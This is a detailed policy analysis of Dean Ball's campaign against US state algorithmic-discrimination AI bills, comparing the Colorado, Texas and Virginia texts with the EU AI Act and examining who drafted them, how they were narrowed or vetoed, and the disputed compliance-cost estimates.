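# Dean Ball's campaign against state algorithmic-discrimination bills, and what became of the bills

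## The bills, and Ball's claim that they copied the EU AI Act

In 2024 and 2025, legislators in about a dozen US states introduced bills against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment of a legally protected group, or unlawful impact on it, resulting from the use of an AI system. The bills would have made businesses assess and document the risk of such discrimination before using AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. Only Colorado enacted one in close to its original form, and the state later replaced it with a narrower law about notices, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

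Dean W. Ball, who wrote the newsletter Hyperdimensional, was a persistent critic of these bills. The podcast From the New World introduced him at the time as a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a non-resident fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. He argued that the bills brought the European Union's AI Act to America. The EU adopted that law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places heavy requirements on a longer list of "high-risk" ones.

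### The Colorado pattern

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) on 17 May 2024, with duties due to begin on 1 February 2026. Its scope depended on its definition of a high-risk system as one that made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to, or terms for, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A substantial factor was an AI output that assisted in making such a decision and could alter its outcome.

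If developers and deployers of high-risk systems knew that a system might discriminate against consumers, or could reasonably have foreseen it, they had to guard against that risk with "reasonable care". This is the standard of negligence law, under which a party is liable if it fails to take the precautions a reasonable party would take. A company that carried out the statute's other duties was presumed to have met the standard, though the presumption could be rebutted.

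Developers, who build or substantially modify a system, had to give their customers documentation of its foreseeable and inappropriate uses, the type of training data, its known limitations, how the developer had tested it for discrimination, and how a person should monitor it in use. If a developer learned that its system had caused discrimination, or probably had, it had to tell the attorney general and its known customers within ninety days.

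Deployers, the businesses that use the system, had more duties. They had to run a risk management program, write an impact assessment every year and within ninety days of a substantial modification, and notify people before the decision. Anyone who received an adverse decision could demand the principal reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Firms with fewer than fifty employees were exempt from the program and the assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data, but they kept the duty of care and the notices. Only the attorney general could enforce these requirements.

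Whether a business had to meet all of these requirements or none of them depended on the meaning of "substantial factor". Suppose a company with two hundred employees receives four hundred applications for one job. A manager gives the résumés to ChatGPT, asks for the best twenty, reads those twenty and picks someone. ChatGPT's output determined which résumés the manager read, though the manager made the hire. Ball used a shorter version of this case in his February 2025 essay on Hyperdimensional, and answered "Maybe!" to the question of whether the filter is a substantial factor.

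The answer looks closer to yes under Colorado's wording. The shortlist assists in the decision and can alter its outcome, and the legislature expressly included any AI recommendation about a person that serves as a basis for the decision. Colorado excluded ordinary chatbots from the high-risk category if they ran under a policy against discriminatory content, but not once they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

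Other drafts treat the same manager differently. A Senate committee version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025) covered a decision only if the AI output was its "principal basis", meaning that the output was used without human review or without meaningful human consideration. That test excludes the manager's choice among the twenty finalists, but it is less clear whether it excludes the rejection of the 380 applicants whose applications nobody read. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, counted the test among the industry-friendly limits in the bill that passed. In the Texas bill of January 2025, the AI output had to weigh more heavily than any other factor in the decision.

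Advocates had a reason to want the wider wording. New York City's 2021 Local Law 144 covered a narrower set of hiring tools, and by Ball's account its critics complained that employers could avoid it with even cursory human review. Colorado never settled the question. Ball noted that the state's task force reported "firm disagreement" over the term in January 2025, after months of meetings.

### The essays and their four claims

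Ball had worked out his general position before Colorado's bill became law. In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, posted on Hyperdimensional the day OpenAI released that model in May 2024, he distinguished three levels at which a government might regulate. The government can oversee the most capable models themselves. It can write rules for each anticipated use of AI, such as in classrooms, police departments and insurance companies, which is how he described the European approach. Or it can do what Ball favoured, which was to regulate conduct, on the view that fraud is fraud whatever tool the fraudster uses, and update existing law where AI exposes a gap.

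The campaign proper began in autumn 2024 with "California, Hold My Beer", a Hyperdimensional post about the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, or TRAIGA, then a draft by the Texas Republican Giovanni Capriglione. California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models, and Ball thought the Texas draft reached much further. *Texas Plows Ahead*, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published, followed on 2 January 2025, after Capriglione had filed the bill as HB 1709. Ball credited him with narrowing the definition of "substantial factor" and dropping the right of private parties to sue, but still judged it the most aggressive AI bill in America with a serious chance of passing.

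Five days later, Ball made the argument in Tech Policy Press in *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* (2025). *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025), published on 13 February, was his fullest statement of it. It gave a single account of the state bills and listed ten states with similar measures pending or on the way. A year later, in *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), he called the essays a "multi-month series of diatribes".

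Four claims run through the series, and each could be true without the others:

- Regulating the uses of AI is the wrong approach.
- The text of the bills is European.
- State legislators coordinated the drafting, through a working group that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, convened.
- The bills would cost far more than they were worth.

The objection to regulating uses is strongest for general-purpose models. A bank's statistical model of loan repayment has one or a few uses, and Ball conceded in Tech Policy Press that impact assessments "might make some sense" there, since the training data may reflect past discrimination. A single business can use a chatbot in thousands of ways. If each use needs its own assessment, this form of regulation does not suit the technology.

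He took this too far in the January essay on Hyperdimensional, which lists seven uses of AI in hiring that would, on his reading, each need an assessment in Texas: writing the job description, placing advertisements, screening out bots, filtering applicants, scheduling interviews, parsing résumés and setting the salary. Filtering surely qualifies. But the definition he quotes required the AI output to be likely to alter the decision and to outweigh every other factor in it, and employers don't consider interview-scheduling software when they choose between candidates. A nervous company might file the paperwork anyway, which is a fair but separate worry. Colorado's text also allowed a single assessment to cover a comparable set of systems, which would have reduced the number of assessments.

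Readers can check Ball's claim that the bills copied the EU AI Act by comparing the texts, but they need other evidence to establish who drafted the bills and what they would have cost. The claim also matters to the argument over costs, because Ball took an estimate of what the AI Act would cost European businesses and applied it to the state bills on the grounds that the laws were so alike.

### The texts side by side

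Ball's best evidence of copying is a set of exemptions. The AI Act lists sensitive uses, and Article 6(3) then gives four cases in which a system is exempt because it plays only a minor part in such a use. A committee version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024), a bill that failed, included all four, as did HB 2094 a year later. Colorado's bill included two of them.

| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Virginia HB 747 (February 2024) | Colorado SB 24-205 (May 2024) | Virginia HB 2094 (February 2025 draft) |
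|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Present | Present | Present |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Present | Absent | Present |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without displacing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Present, almost word for word | Present, with "sufficient" review for "proper" review | Present, without the condition on human review |
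| Preparatory task for an assessment | Present | Absent | Present |

The EU AI Act and the Virginia bill share the phrase "narrow procedural task" and three others in the same order, which two legislatures would not have written independently. The dates are also consistent with copying, since EU negotiators reached their deal in December 2023 and the Virginia committee version is from 5 February 2024.

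HB 2094 contains more European text than Ball quoted. The draft of 12 February 2025 would have made developers of high-risk generative systems label synthetic content, with a lighter rule for any "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional analogous work or program". Article 50 of the AI Act has the same phrase, with an "or" before "analogous". The draft's next exceptions, for "standard editing" and for detecting crime, also follow Article 50. Both Virginia bills also use the stock formula of EU product legislation, presuming that a system that conforms to a recognised standard, "or parts thereof", conforms to the law. HB 2094 applies this formula to American and international frameworks instead of the EU's harmonised standards.

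The bills did copy the AI Act, and Virginia's copied more of it than Ball showed. But the copied exemptions take systems out of the law. In Virginia, a company that filters résumés could try to argue that its filter performs only a preparatory task. That argument was not available in Colorado, which borrowed less. Virginia's exemptions are even broader than the AI Act's, because the Act withholds the four exemptions from any listed system that profiles individuals, and neither Virginia bill has that override.

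For the Texas bill, Ball pointed to a different part of the AI Act, its list of prohibited uses. The EU forbids AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Capriglione's first draft broadened the EU's ban to every setting, forbidding anyone to develop or deploy a system "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without express consent. Ball observed that every current language model can do this, so the draft would have outlawed them all, apparently by accident. The law firm Goodwin (2025) likewise described Capriglione's original proposal as resembling a cross between Colorado's act and the EU's.

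The resemblance is weaker in the impact assessments, where Ball set the European list of contents beside Virginia's. The AI Act's "fundamental rights impact assessment" covers the process in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often it will be used, the groups of people it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, human oversight, and what happens if the risks materialise, including complaint mechanisms. Colorado's assessment covered purpose and benefits, risks of algorithmic discrimination and steps against them, input data and outputs, any data used for customisation, performance metrics, transparency measures and monitoring after deployment. Both cover purpose, risk and oversight, as almost any risk assessment would, but the wording does not match. Ball's extract from Virginia also skips items three to five, and the corresponding items in Colorado's list (data,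 customisation and metrics) have no counterpart in the European passage he quotes.

Ball also overstated how widely the European assessment is required. Article 27 of the AI Act requires it only from public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. An ordinary private employer that filters résumés with AI does not have to write one, although the Act lists résumé filtering as high-risk. Ball also said the Act makes that employer write a risk management plan, but that duty belongs to the company that supplies the system. Colorado would have required the employer to write both documents. This difference weakens Ball's claim that the American bills copied the AI Act, though it supports his argument that they could be worse.

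The states copied one another much more than they copied the EU AI Act. The closest match is between Colorado's law and the Texas draft that Ball quoted in autumn 2024. The Texas draft's impact assessment has eight items. The first seven are Colorado's seven, in the same order and almost the same words, and the eighth adds cybersecurity. Colorado, Texas and Virginia also shared a list of exempt technologies that includes calculators, spell-checking, spreadsheets and web caching, and the AI Act has nothing like it. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, found "algorithmic discrimination" in 24 bills that March and impact assessment requirements in 21. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, traced the common core to the Colorado and Connecticut bills of 2024.

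### Negligence and civil rights

The AI Act and the state bills also regulate in different ways. The AI Act is modeled on EU product-safety law. Before a supplier puts a high-risk system on the market, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets set requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the supplier performs the check itself. Colorado required no such assessment before sale. Instead, the attorney general would consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Ball knew about this difference and counted it against the states, since the EU had just backed away from a separate attempt to impose liability for AI.

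The state bills also differ from the AI Act in the harms they address. The Act covers health, safety and fundamental rights in general, while the state bills addressed discrimination. They did so in the language of American civil-rights law, which brings in disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group, even if nobody meant it to. The US Supreme Court accepted the theory in employment cases in 1971, and Congress later wrote it into statute.

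Ball argued in January 2025 that the bills depended on counting unintentional discrimination. If only intentional discrimination counted, companies would write long documents saying that they did not intend to discriminate, and most of the advance duties would be pointless. This is a persuasive account of the design, since an impact assessment is a search for harm that nobody intended. He was less careful in the autumn essay, where he wrote that a differential impact alone would establish algorithmic discrimination. The definition he quoted covers only "unlawful" impact, and under federal employment law an employer can defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity. By February he was himself saying that algorithmic discrimination was already actionable and that the bills were new in acting before the harm occurred.

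Ball also listed American precursors to the bills: President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a budget-office memo on how federal agencies use AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Colorado General Assembly named the NIST framework in its statute as a benchmark for a deployer's risk program. It also gave companies that followed the framework, together with an international standard, a defence if they found and cured their own violations.

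Ball wrote that it was "a fact" that the bills imported major parts of the AI Act. That is fair for Virginia's bill, which contains whole provisions from the Act, one of them with a word missing. It is also true of the prohibited uses in the Texas draft. But it overstates the case for Colorado, the only state that enacted such a bill. Colorado's law has in common with the Act two exemptions, a rule on telling people that they are talking to a machine, and the general scheme of sorting uses by risk. Their shared definition of an AI system is poor evidence of copying, because Colorado and the EU both drew on wording from the OECD, to which the United States belongs. None of the three bills includes the conformity assessment at the centre of the AI Act, so a European cost estimate is at best a rough guide to what an American deployer would have spent.

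Ball called the process the Brussels Effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. It can happen because multinational firms find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere, or because foreign legislators copy the text. Ball mostly describes copying. In his account, American states passed their own privacy laws after the EU's privacy regulation of 2016, a profession grew up to write the assessments those laws required, and the same people then turned to AI. The text of Colorado's SB 24-205 supports part of this account. Its definition of "consequential decision" centers on "legal or similarly significant" effects, a phrase that goes back to the EU privacy regulation, and the bill itself refers to the same phrase in Colorado's privacy law.

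The other route, through firms that already comply in Europe, had barely begun to operate. The AI Act's main high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, six months after Colorado's law was originally due to start. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those duties to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

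## Texas: who drafted the bill, and how it was narrowed

Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican state representative who sponsored TRAIGA, circulated a draft in October 2024, filed a revision as HB 1709 in December, and replaced that with HB 149 on 14 March 2025. The first two versions follow Colorado's pattern of duties and add a list of banned uses. HB 149, which became law, keeps the name and some of the bans but drops nearly all the duties on private companies.

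### What the three versions required

The table lists the main terms of Capriglione's draft *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, his *H.B. No. 1709*, and the final text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*.

| | October 2024 draft | HB 1709 | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Unlawful differential treatment or impact | Unlawful discrimination under state or federal law | Developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully; disparate impact alone does not prove intent |
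| Who is covered | Developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems, except small businesses | The same | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas, small businesses included; extra rules for government |
| Role of AI in the decision | "Contributing factor", considered alone or with other criteria | "Substantial factor", weighed above every other factor | No test |
| Advance duties | Reasonable care, developer reports, risk policies, consumer notices, impact assessments twice a year | The same, with yearly assessments | Notices from government agencies and health-care providers that they use AI |
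| Prohibited uses | Manipulation, social scoring, biometric capture, inferring emotions or sensitive traits, exploiting personal traits, unlawful sexual images | The same without emotions, and with narrower wording on biometrics and traits | Intentional incitement to self-harm, violence or crime; AI meant solely to infringe constitutional rights; unlawful sexual content; for government only, social scoring and some biometric identification |
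| AI Council | Could adopt rules | Could adopt rules | Cannot adopt binding rules |
| Ordinary fine per violation | $5,000–$10,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | $10,000–$12,000 |
| Fine if incurable | $40,000–$100,000 | $80,000–$200,000 | $80,000–$200,000 |
| Time to cure | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Who may sue | Attorney general; consumers, over prohibited uses | Attorney general | Attorney general |

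Ball welcomed the removal of the private right to sue in HB 1709, but that right was limited. Consumers could have sued only over a prohibited use, and could have won a declaration, an injunction and legal costs, but no damages. In the same revision, Capriglione raised the ordinary fine tenfold.

HB 149 covers more companies than either earlier text, because it has no exemption for small businesses, but it requires far less of them. If a manager has ChatGPT cut four hundred job applications to twenty, HB 149 does not require her company to assess the filter's impact or give notice, and it imposes no duty of care. The company violates HB 149 only if it deployed the filter intending to discriminate unlawfully. If the filter rejects older applicants without anyone intending it, the attorney general can use the pattern as evidence of intent but needs other evidence too. Federal employment law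 still covers unintended effects. Banks and insurers face even fewer restrictions under HB 149. A federally insured bank complies with the discrimination clause if it complies with banking law, and the clause does not apply to insurance services already subject to insurance-discrimination statutes.

Some of HB 1709's paperwork remains in the law in another form. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general may demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring. Most of that list comes from HB 1709's impact assessment, including the phrase "oversight, use, and learning process". A company can also escape liability if it finds its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while following a recognised risk framework such as NIST's, so companies still have a reason to keep records. Ferraro and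 Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, expected the law to expose many private businesses to regulatory review, even though it prohibits only a few intentional harms.

### Ball's objections and the hiring example

Ball was right that the October draft's emotion ban would have covered ordinary chatbots. Its exception for express consent might not have exempted them, because a model that can infer emotion can infer it from a message about someone who never consented. A nearby clause banned systems capable of inferring race, sex, religion or political opinions from biometric identifiers. Ball pointed out on Hyperdimensional that GPT-4o could tell from his voice that he was a man.

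Capriglione removed the emotion clause from HB 1709 and limited the other clause to systems with the "specific purpose" of inferring such traits. But he left "capable of producing" in the ban on unlawful sexual images and deepfakes, which, read literally, would have covered many general image generators. HB 149's version of the ban requires "sole intent" instead.

Ball's objection to the AI Council is harder to judge. Both early texts let the Council adopt rules that included "standards for ethical artificial intelligence development and deployment". Ball took this to mean that one agency could regulate nearly everything about AI in Texas, with the force of law. The wording is broad, but the rules had to be "necessary to administer its duties", and those duties were largely advisory. The fines applied to violations of a separate chapter on companies' duties and prohibited uses. Ball also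 wrote that the Council could sue or otherwise enforce HB 1709, but the bill gave that power to the attorney general and let licensing agencies sanction their own licensees. A company's lawyer would still have worried about how the Council might use its rulemaking clause.

Ball's most concrete attempt to show what HB 1709 would cost was a hiring example he published on Hyperdimensional in January 2025. He estimated that an employer using all seven of the AI tools he listed could be fined $350,000 to $1.4 million for failing to write an impact assessment for each, or to follow its own plans. The lower figure is seven violations at the $50,000 minimum. He did not explain the higher figure, which equals seven violations at $200,000, the maximum for violations that cannot be cured, or fourteen at $100,000.

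Under HB 1709, an AI tool's output was a substantial factor only if it outweighed every other factor. Two of the seven tools fairly clearly meet this definition. The filter that rejects most applicants decides what happens to them, and the tool that sets the salary decides a term of the job. Three tools don't meet it, because an employer doesn't weigh a candidate's experience against the software that wrote the job description, scheduled the interview or extracted text from the résumé.

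Ball has a better case on bot screening and advertising. He argued that the bill treated decisions as rare events, when hiring involves many small ones. HB 1709 covered "any decision" with a material effect on access to employment. If blocking a suspected bot counts as a separate decision, the screening tool is the only factor in it, and a real applicant who is blocked loses the chance to get the job. The same reasoning applies to an algorithm that chooses who sees the job advertisement, though the social media platform runs that algorithm, not the employer.

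By this count, the employer needed two assessments and perhaps as many as four. At the ordinary rate, the fines for writing none of them would be $100,000 to $200,000 if two were required, or $200,000 to $400,000 if four were. The attorney general had to give thirty days' notice before suing, and could not sue a company that fixed the violation in that time and documented how. An employer who did not know about the law, a case Ball's example includes, could have written the assessments after getting the notice and paid no fine.

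The example has another problem, which Ball did not raise. HB 1709 defined a consequential decision by its effect on a "consumer", and excluded from that term anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context". A job applicant seems to fit the exclusion, but the bill also listed employment among the decisions it covered. A court would have had to either read the exclusion narrowly or leave the employment item with almost nothing to cover. The October draft did not have this exclusion.

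Ball also expected the assessments to need constant rewriting, because developers update frontier models almost monthly. HB 1709 required a new assessment each year, and otherwise only after a deliberate change that "reasonably increases the risk of algorithmic discrimination". Most routine updates would not meet that test, though someone would have had to check. The example overstates the bill's cost, but a business reading HB 1709 could not have been sure how many of the seven tools the bill covered.

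### The dispute over who drafted the bill

Ball's account of who wrote TRAIGA changed. In an autumn 2024 essay, he wrote that a "well-funded, sophisticated organization" had drafted the bill's core, and he named the Future of Privacy Forum as the leader of the effort. By February 2025 he thought it "impossible to say who 'led'" the bills, and claimed only that it was hard to believe the Forum was an entirely neutral facilitator. That claim was much weaker and closer to what he could support.

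Ball's evidence starts with the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. In October 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced that the group had over 200 state lawmakers from more than 45 states. The Forum described itself as a neutral facilitator and said that a steering committee set the agenda. According to Tech Policy Press's *2025 May Be the Year of AI Legislation*, several lawmakers had asked the Forum to take on that role in 2023.

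Michelle Maldonado in Virginia, Robert Rodriguez in Colorado, James Maroney in Connecticut and Capriglione were all on the steering committee, and Ball noticed that their bills used the same mechanisms and often the same language. In February he said the same of "nearly every" legislator on the committee, but his own list of bills doesn't support that. Ten of the committee's eleven members were legislators. Ball's list and Colorado's law together cover the states of five of them and leave out Alaska, Florida, Minnesota and New York, though he expected more bills to follow.

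The lawmakers' own account is better evidence of coordination than matching phrases. More than sixty legislators from 32 states, including Capriglione, signed an open letter dated 12 December 2024 saying that they had worked together since 2022. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published it as *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024). The legislators planned to release "draft models of legislation" by the beginning of January, and added that a model written by some members did not imply endorsement by the rest. Those models came too late to be the source of TRAIGA, which was already public in October.

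The Forum's part in it remains in dispute. On 25 February 2025 its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, denied that the Forum tried to import European-style regulation. He wrote that it had played no role in the Texas bill and had taken no position on it. He said Capriglione had worked on the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group once led by Brooke Rollins, President Trump's agriculture secretary. Polonetsky announced that the Forum would stop supporting the Working Group because misperceptions about the group might spread to the Forum's larger mission.

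He had an obvious interest in saying all this, and outside evidence only partly supports it. Capriglione spoke on a Foundation panel about AI policy in November 2024, as Cacciatore reported in *Texas Lawmaker Proposes Measure to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Development*, but that shows contact, not joint drafting. According to Industry Insider's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*, the October text also included recommendations that a Texas legislative caucus had requested that January, such as limiting the rules to high-risk systems.

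The Future of Privacy Forum did more than arrange meetings. In a report on the state bills of 2023 and 2024, it wrote that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". Ball added that its staff had published broadly supportive op-eds and that lawmakers had publicly thanked them. This makes the Forum's strict neutrality doubtful, but it does not show that anyone there wrote or steered the text of the Texas bill. The wording the bill shares with Colorado's law doesn't show it either, because that law had been public since May 2024 and anyone working for Capriglione could have copied it.

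Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the charge on 7 April 2025. His letter to Polonetsky (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025) is mostly about federal grants, but a footnote lists the Texas, Virginia and Colorado measures among laws "developed with FPF's assistance". It cites no source for the assistance. His press release, the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, went further, calling the Forum "a key player" in creating TRAIGA and describing the original bill as having a "pre-approval testing mandate". Both early texts would have required companies to assess risks before deployment, but not to get anyone's approval. Cruz also demanded lists of the Forum's meetings and of the staff who had worked with the Working Group. Those records might settle whether the Forum helped draft the bills, but his letter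 did not include any.

### Why Capriglione rewrote it

Capriglione was still defending HB 1709 in February 2025, when he told a reporter that Texans had "valid reasons" to demand accountability for AI. He scrapped the bill the next month. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* quotes a director of the legislature's technology caucus, who credited "stakeholder input" from "various groups over the past few months" but did not name the groups.

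Cruz's letter cannot have caused the main change, because the text that Capriglione filed as *H.B. No. 149* on 14 March already required intent and barred the Council from making rules. The letter came more than three weeks later, after a House committee had approved a revised version on 2 April, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025), though Cruz may have made his views known in private earlier. Virginia's veto also came after the filing. Czerniawski (2025), of the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, cited it to the Texas committee on 26 March as something that had just happened.

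Free-market groups began opposing the bill before it was filed as HB 1709. Two dozen signatories, not including Ball, sent Texas legislators a letter, which Texas Policy Research (2024) dates to December, opposing the October draft as a "blue-state model that hampers innovation". R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, the full text of the letter, criticizes the draft's compliance costs, weak protection for open-source projects and burden on small firms, and recommends Utah's lighter law.

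Pluribus News reported that the groups' criticism became more widely accepted because of the new Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI and its warnings about competition with China. The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, gives much the same explanation in *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, but puts more of the blame on technology lobbyists. Observers on different sides thus agree that organised opposition and a new political climate in Washington changed the bill. This is the best-supported explanation, though it does not show how much of the change was due to the companies and how much to the conservative groups.

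Ball's influence is harder to establish. One piece of evidence for it is that the coalition letter does not mention disparate impact, which Ball had made central. In January he wrote that HB 1709 would leave companies open to disparate-impact claims unless the definition explicitly excluded them, and two months later HB 149 provided that disparate impact alone was not enough. Similarly, the emotion clause disappeared between his autumn essay and the December filing. But Ball himself called disparate impact "among the most culturally contentious issues of the past decade", and a Texas Republican would have known without reading him that the party disliked it. Ball's essays could have supplied arguments to people who already wanted the bill narrowed, but nothing in the caucus director's quoted explanation points to him.

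The new text fits Ball's argument that the advance duties made sense only if the law covered unintentional discrimination, since Capriglione dropped the duties and that coverage together. This is weak confirmation, because opponents had separate reasons to dislike each. Documentation can also help enforce a law about intent by showing what a company knew about its system's effects, and the attorney general's power to demand it reflects that use.

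Opposition mostly faded after the rewrite. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had signed the coalition letter, called it a "sensible course correction", though he objected to a new clause restricting how online platforms could moderate political speech. The legislature later removed that clause, along with a right to appeal harmful AI decisions. In The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025), Kevin Welch, president of the digital-rights group EFF-Austin, praised the bill's attention to "real harms". Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University thought the bill offered a "far more minimalist approach" to AI safety than its predecessor. The House passed it 146 to 3, the Senate passed it 31 to 0, and the House accepted the Senate's amendments 121 to 17. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January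 2026.

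## Virginia's veto, the argument over costs, and the other states

Virginia came closer than any other state to enacting a law like Colorado's. The House of Delegates passed HB 2094, sponsored by the Democratic delegate Michelle Maldonado, by 51 votes to 47 on 4 February 2025. The Senate passed an amended version 21 to 19 on 19 February, and the House accepted the amendments 52 to 46 the next day, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025). Glenn Youngkin, the Republican governor, vetoed the bill on 24 March. An override required two-thirds of both chambers, and the House sustained the veto on 2 April.

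### How the bill shrank

Maldonado's bill started out milder than Colorado's law and became milder still. Her January text covered decisions about the cost or terms of housing, loans and insurance. The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), covered only their "provision or denial". A landlord who used software to set larger deposits for some tenants would not have been covered, so long as he still rented to them.

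Legislators also narrowed the right to reasons and an appeal. The bill originally gave that right to anyone who received an adverse decision, but the final text limited it to decisions that drew on personal data beyond what people had supplied themselves. Legislators also dropped a requirement that banks follow federal or state AI rules as strict as the bill's to be exempt. They did add one significant duty, requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

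The manager who uses ChatGPT to cut four hundred job applications to twenty would probably have had no obligations under this bill. Like HB 1709 in Texas, it listed access to employment among the decisions it covered but excluded anyone acting in an "employment context" from its definition of a consumer. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025) reads this as an exemption for employers. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, still told them to prepare for the bill, though it thought the bill might not cover résumé sorting. Like Colorado's law, the bill also exempted ordinary chatbots, but it lacked Colorado's exception for chatbots that become a substantial factor in a decision.

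The fines in Virginia's bill were small, at up to $1,000 for an ordinary violation and $1,000 to $10,000 for a willful one, plus the state's legal costs. In his Texas example, Ball expected fines of at least $350,000 for seven missing impact assessments. In Virginia, the fines for those seven would have been at most $7,000, or $70,000 if the violations were willful.

Ball was plainly wrong about how Virginia's bill would be enforced. In his February essay on Hyperdimensional, he named Virginia and New Mexico as states whose bills had a private right of action, "meaning anyone can sue". The Virginia bill's introduced and final texts both rule this out, using the same sentence, and leave enforcement to the attorney general alone. The mistake matters because Ball used the threat of private lawsuits to argue that the American bills could cost businesses more than the EU's AI Act. A plaintiff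 suing under civil-rights law might still have obtained a company's impact assessment as evidence, but that is a much smaller risk.

### The veto and R Street's letter

Virginia Governor Youngkin argued in his *Governor's Veto* (2025) that many existing laws already dealt with discrimination, privacy and data use. He also objected that the bill's "rigid framework" could not keep up with the industry and would fall hardest on small firms and startups without legal departments, and that Virginia would lose jobs and investment as a result. He gave no estimate of the cost, and he did not mention Europe or disparate impact, two of Ball's main themes.

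The text of HB 2094 supports Youngkin's point about small firms. The bill had no exemption based on size, while Colorado's law partially exempted small firms.

Ball's writing reached the governor's office at least as a footnote. On 20 February, Adam Thierer and Robert Melvin of the R Street Institute urged Youngkin to veto the bill and copied three of his aides. Their *Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025) cited Ball's essay, then a week old, to support its claim that the bill built on the EU's failed regulatory model.

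The citation shows that an ally found the essay useful in lobbying Youngkin, who would decide on the bill, but not that Youngkin or his aides read it. R Street already opposed the bill. Thierer (2025), in *Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, had made much the same case to a House subcommittee on 27 January. He also cited Ball's November 2024 article in Pirate Wires there to support the claim that states were modeling their bills on European law, so Ball had contributed to R Street's argument before he wrote the February essay.

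Youngkin's warning of "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off" points to a different influence. Vice President JD Vance had said in Paris on 11 February that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and the R Street letter quotes him. The governor's staff could have taken the phrase from the letter, the speech or neither.

He also had plenty of other reasons to veto the bill. It had passed on party lines, and Fisher Phillips reported that many observers expected him to reject it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for a veto. So did Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group whose founder warned that the bill could turn Virginia "from an AI hub into a ghost town", according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025). A Republican governor with those allies would very likely have vetoed the bill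 even if Ball had never written about it.

### Where the 17% came from

Youngkin and Ball both thought such a bill would cost more than it was worth. Citing the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, Ball wrote that complying with the AI Act might raise a company's AI spending by up to 17%, whether it was building AI or using it, though 5–15% was more normal.

The 17% figure comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the European Commission ordered while preparing the Act. They assumed an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated the cost of meeting five requirements the Commission had outlined in 2020. The table lists their figures beside the closest duties in HB 2094.

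| EU requirement | Estimated cost per system | Nearest duty in Virginia's final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Deployer describes the categories of data used |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | Developer documents the system; deployer keeps records for three years |
| Providing information | €3,627 | Developer informs deployers; deployer informs consumers |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Human review of some appeals |
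| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Deployer analyzes validity and reliability, with no set standard to meet |
| Total | €29,277 | |

The total is about 17% of €170,000. But companies would do some of this work without a law, and they get faster at it with practice. Renda and colleagues estimated that these two effects would cut the cost by around 36% by 2025, which brings it down to about 11%.

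CEPS had already corrected the way Ball used the figure. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, published Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which drew on the same study. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. Even then, it applied in full only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. If spending is spread evenly across systems, the average cost is 1.7% of all AI spending, or about 1.1% after the 36% reduction.

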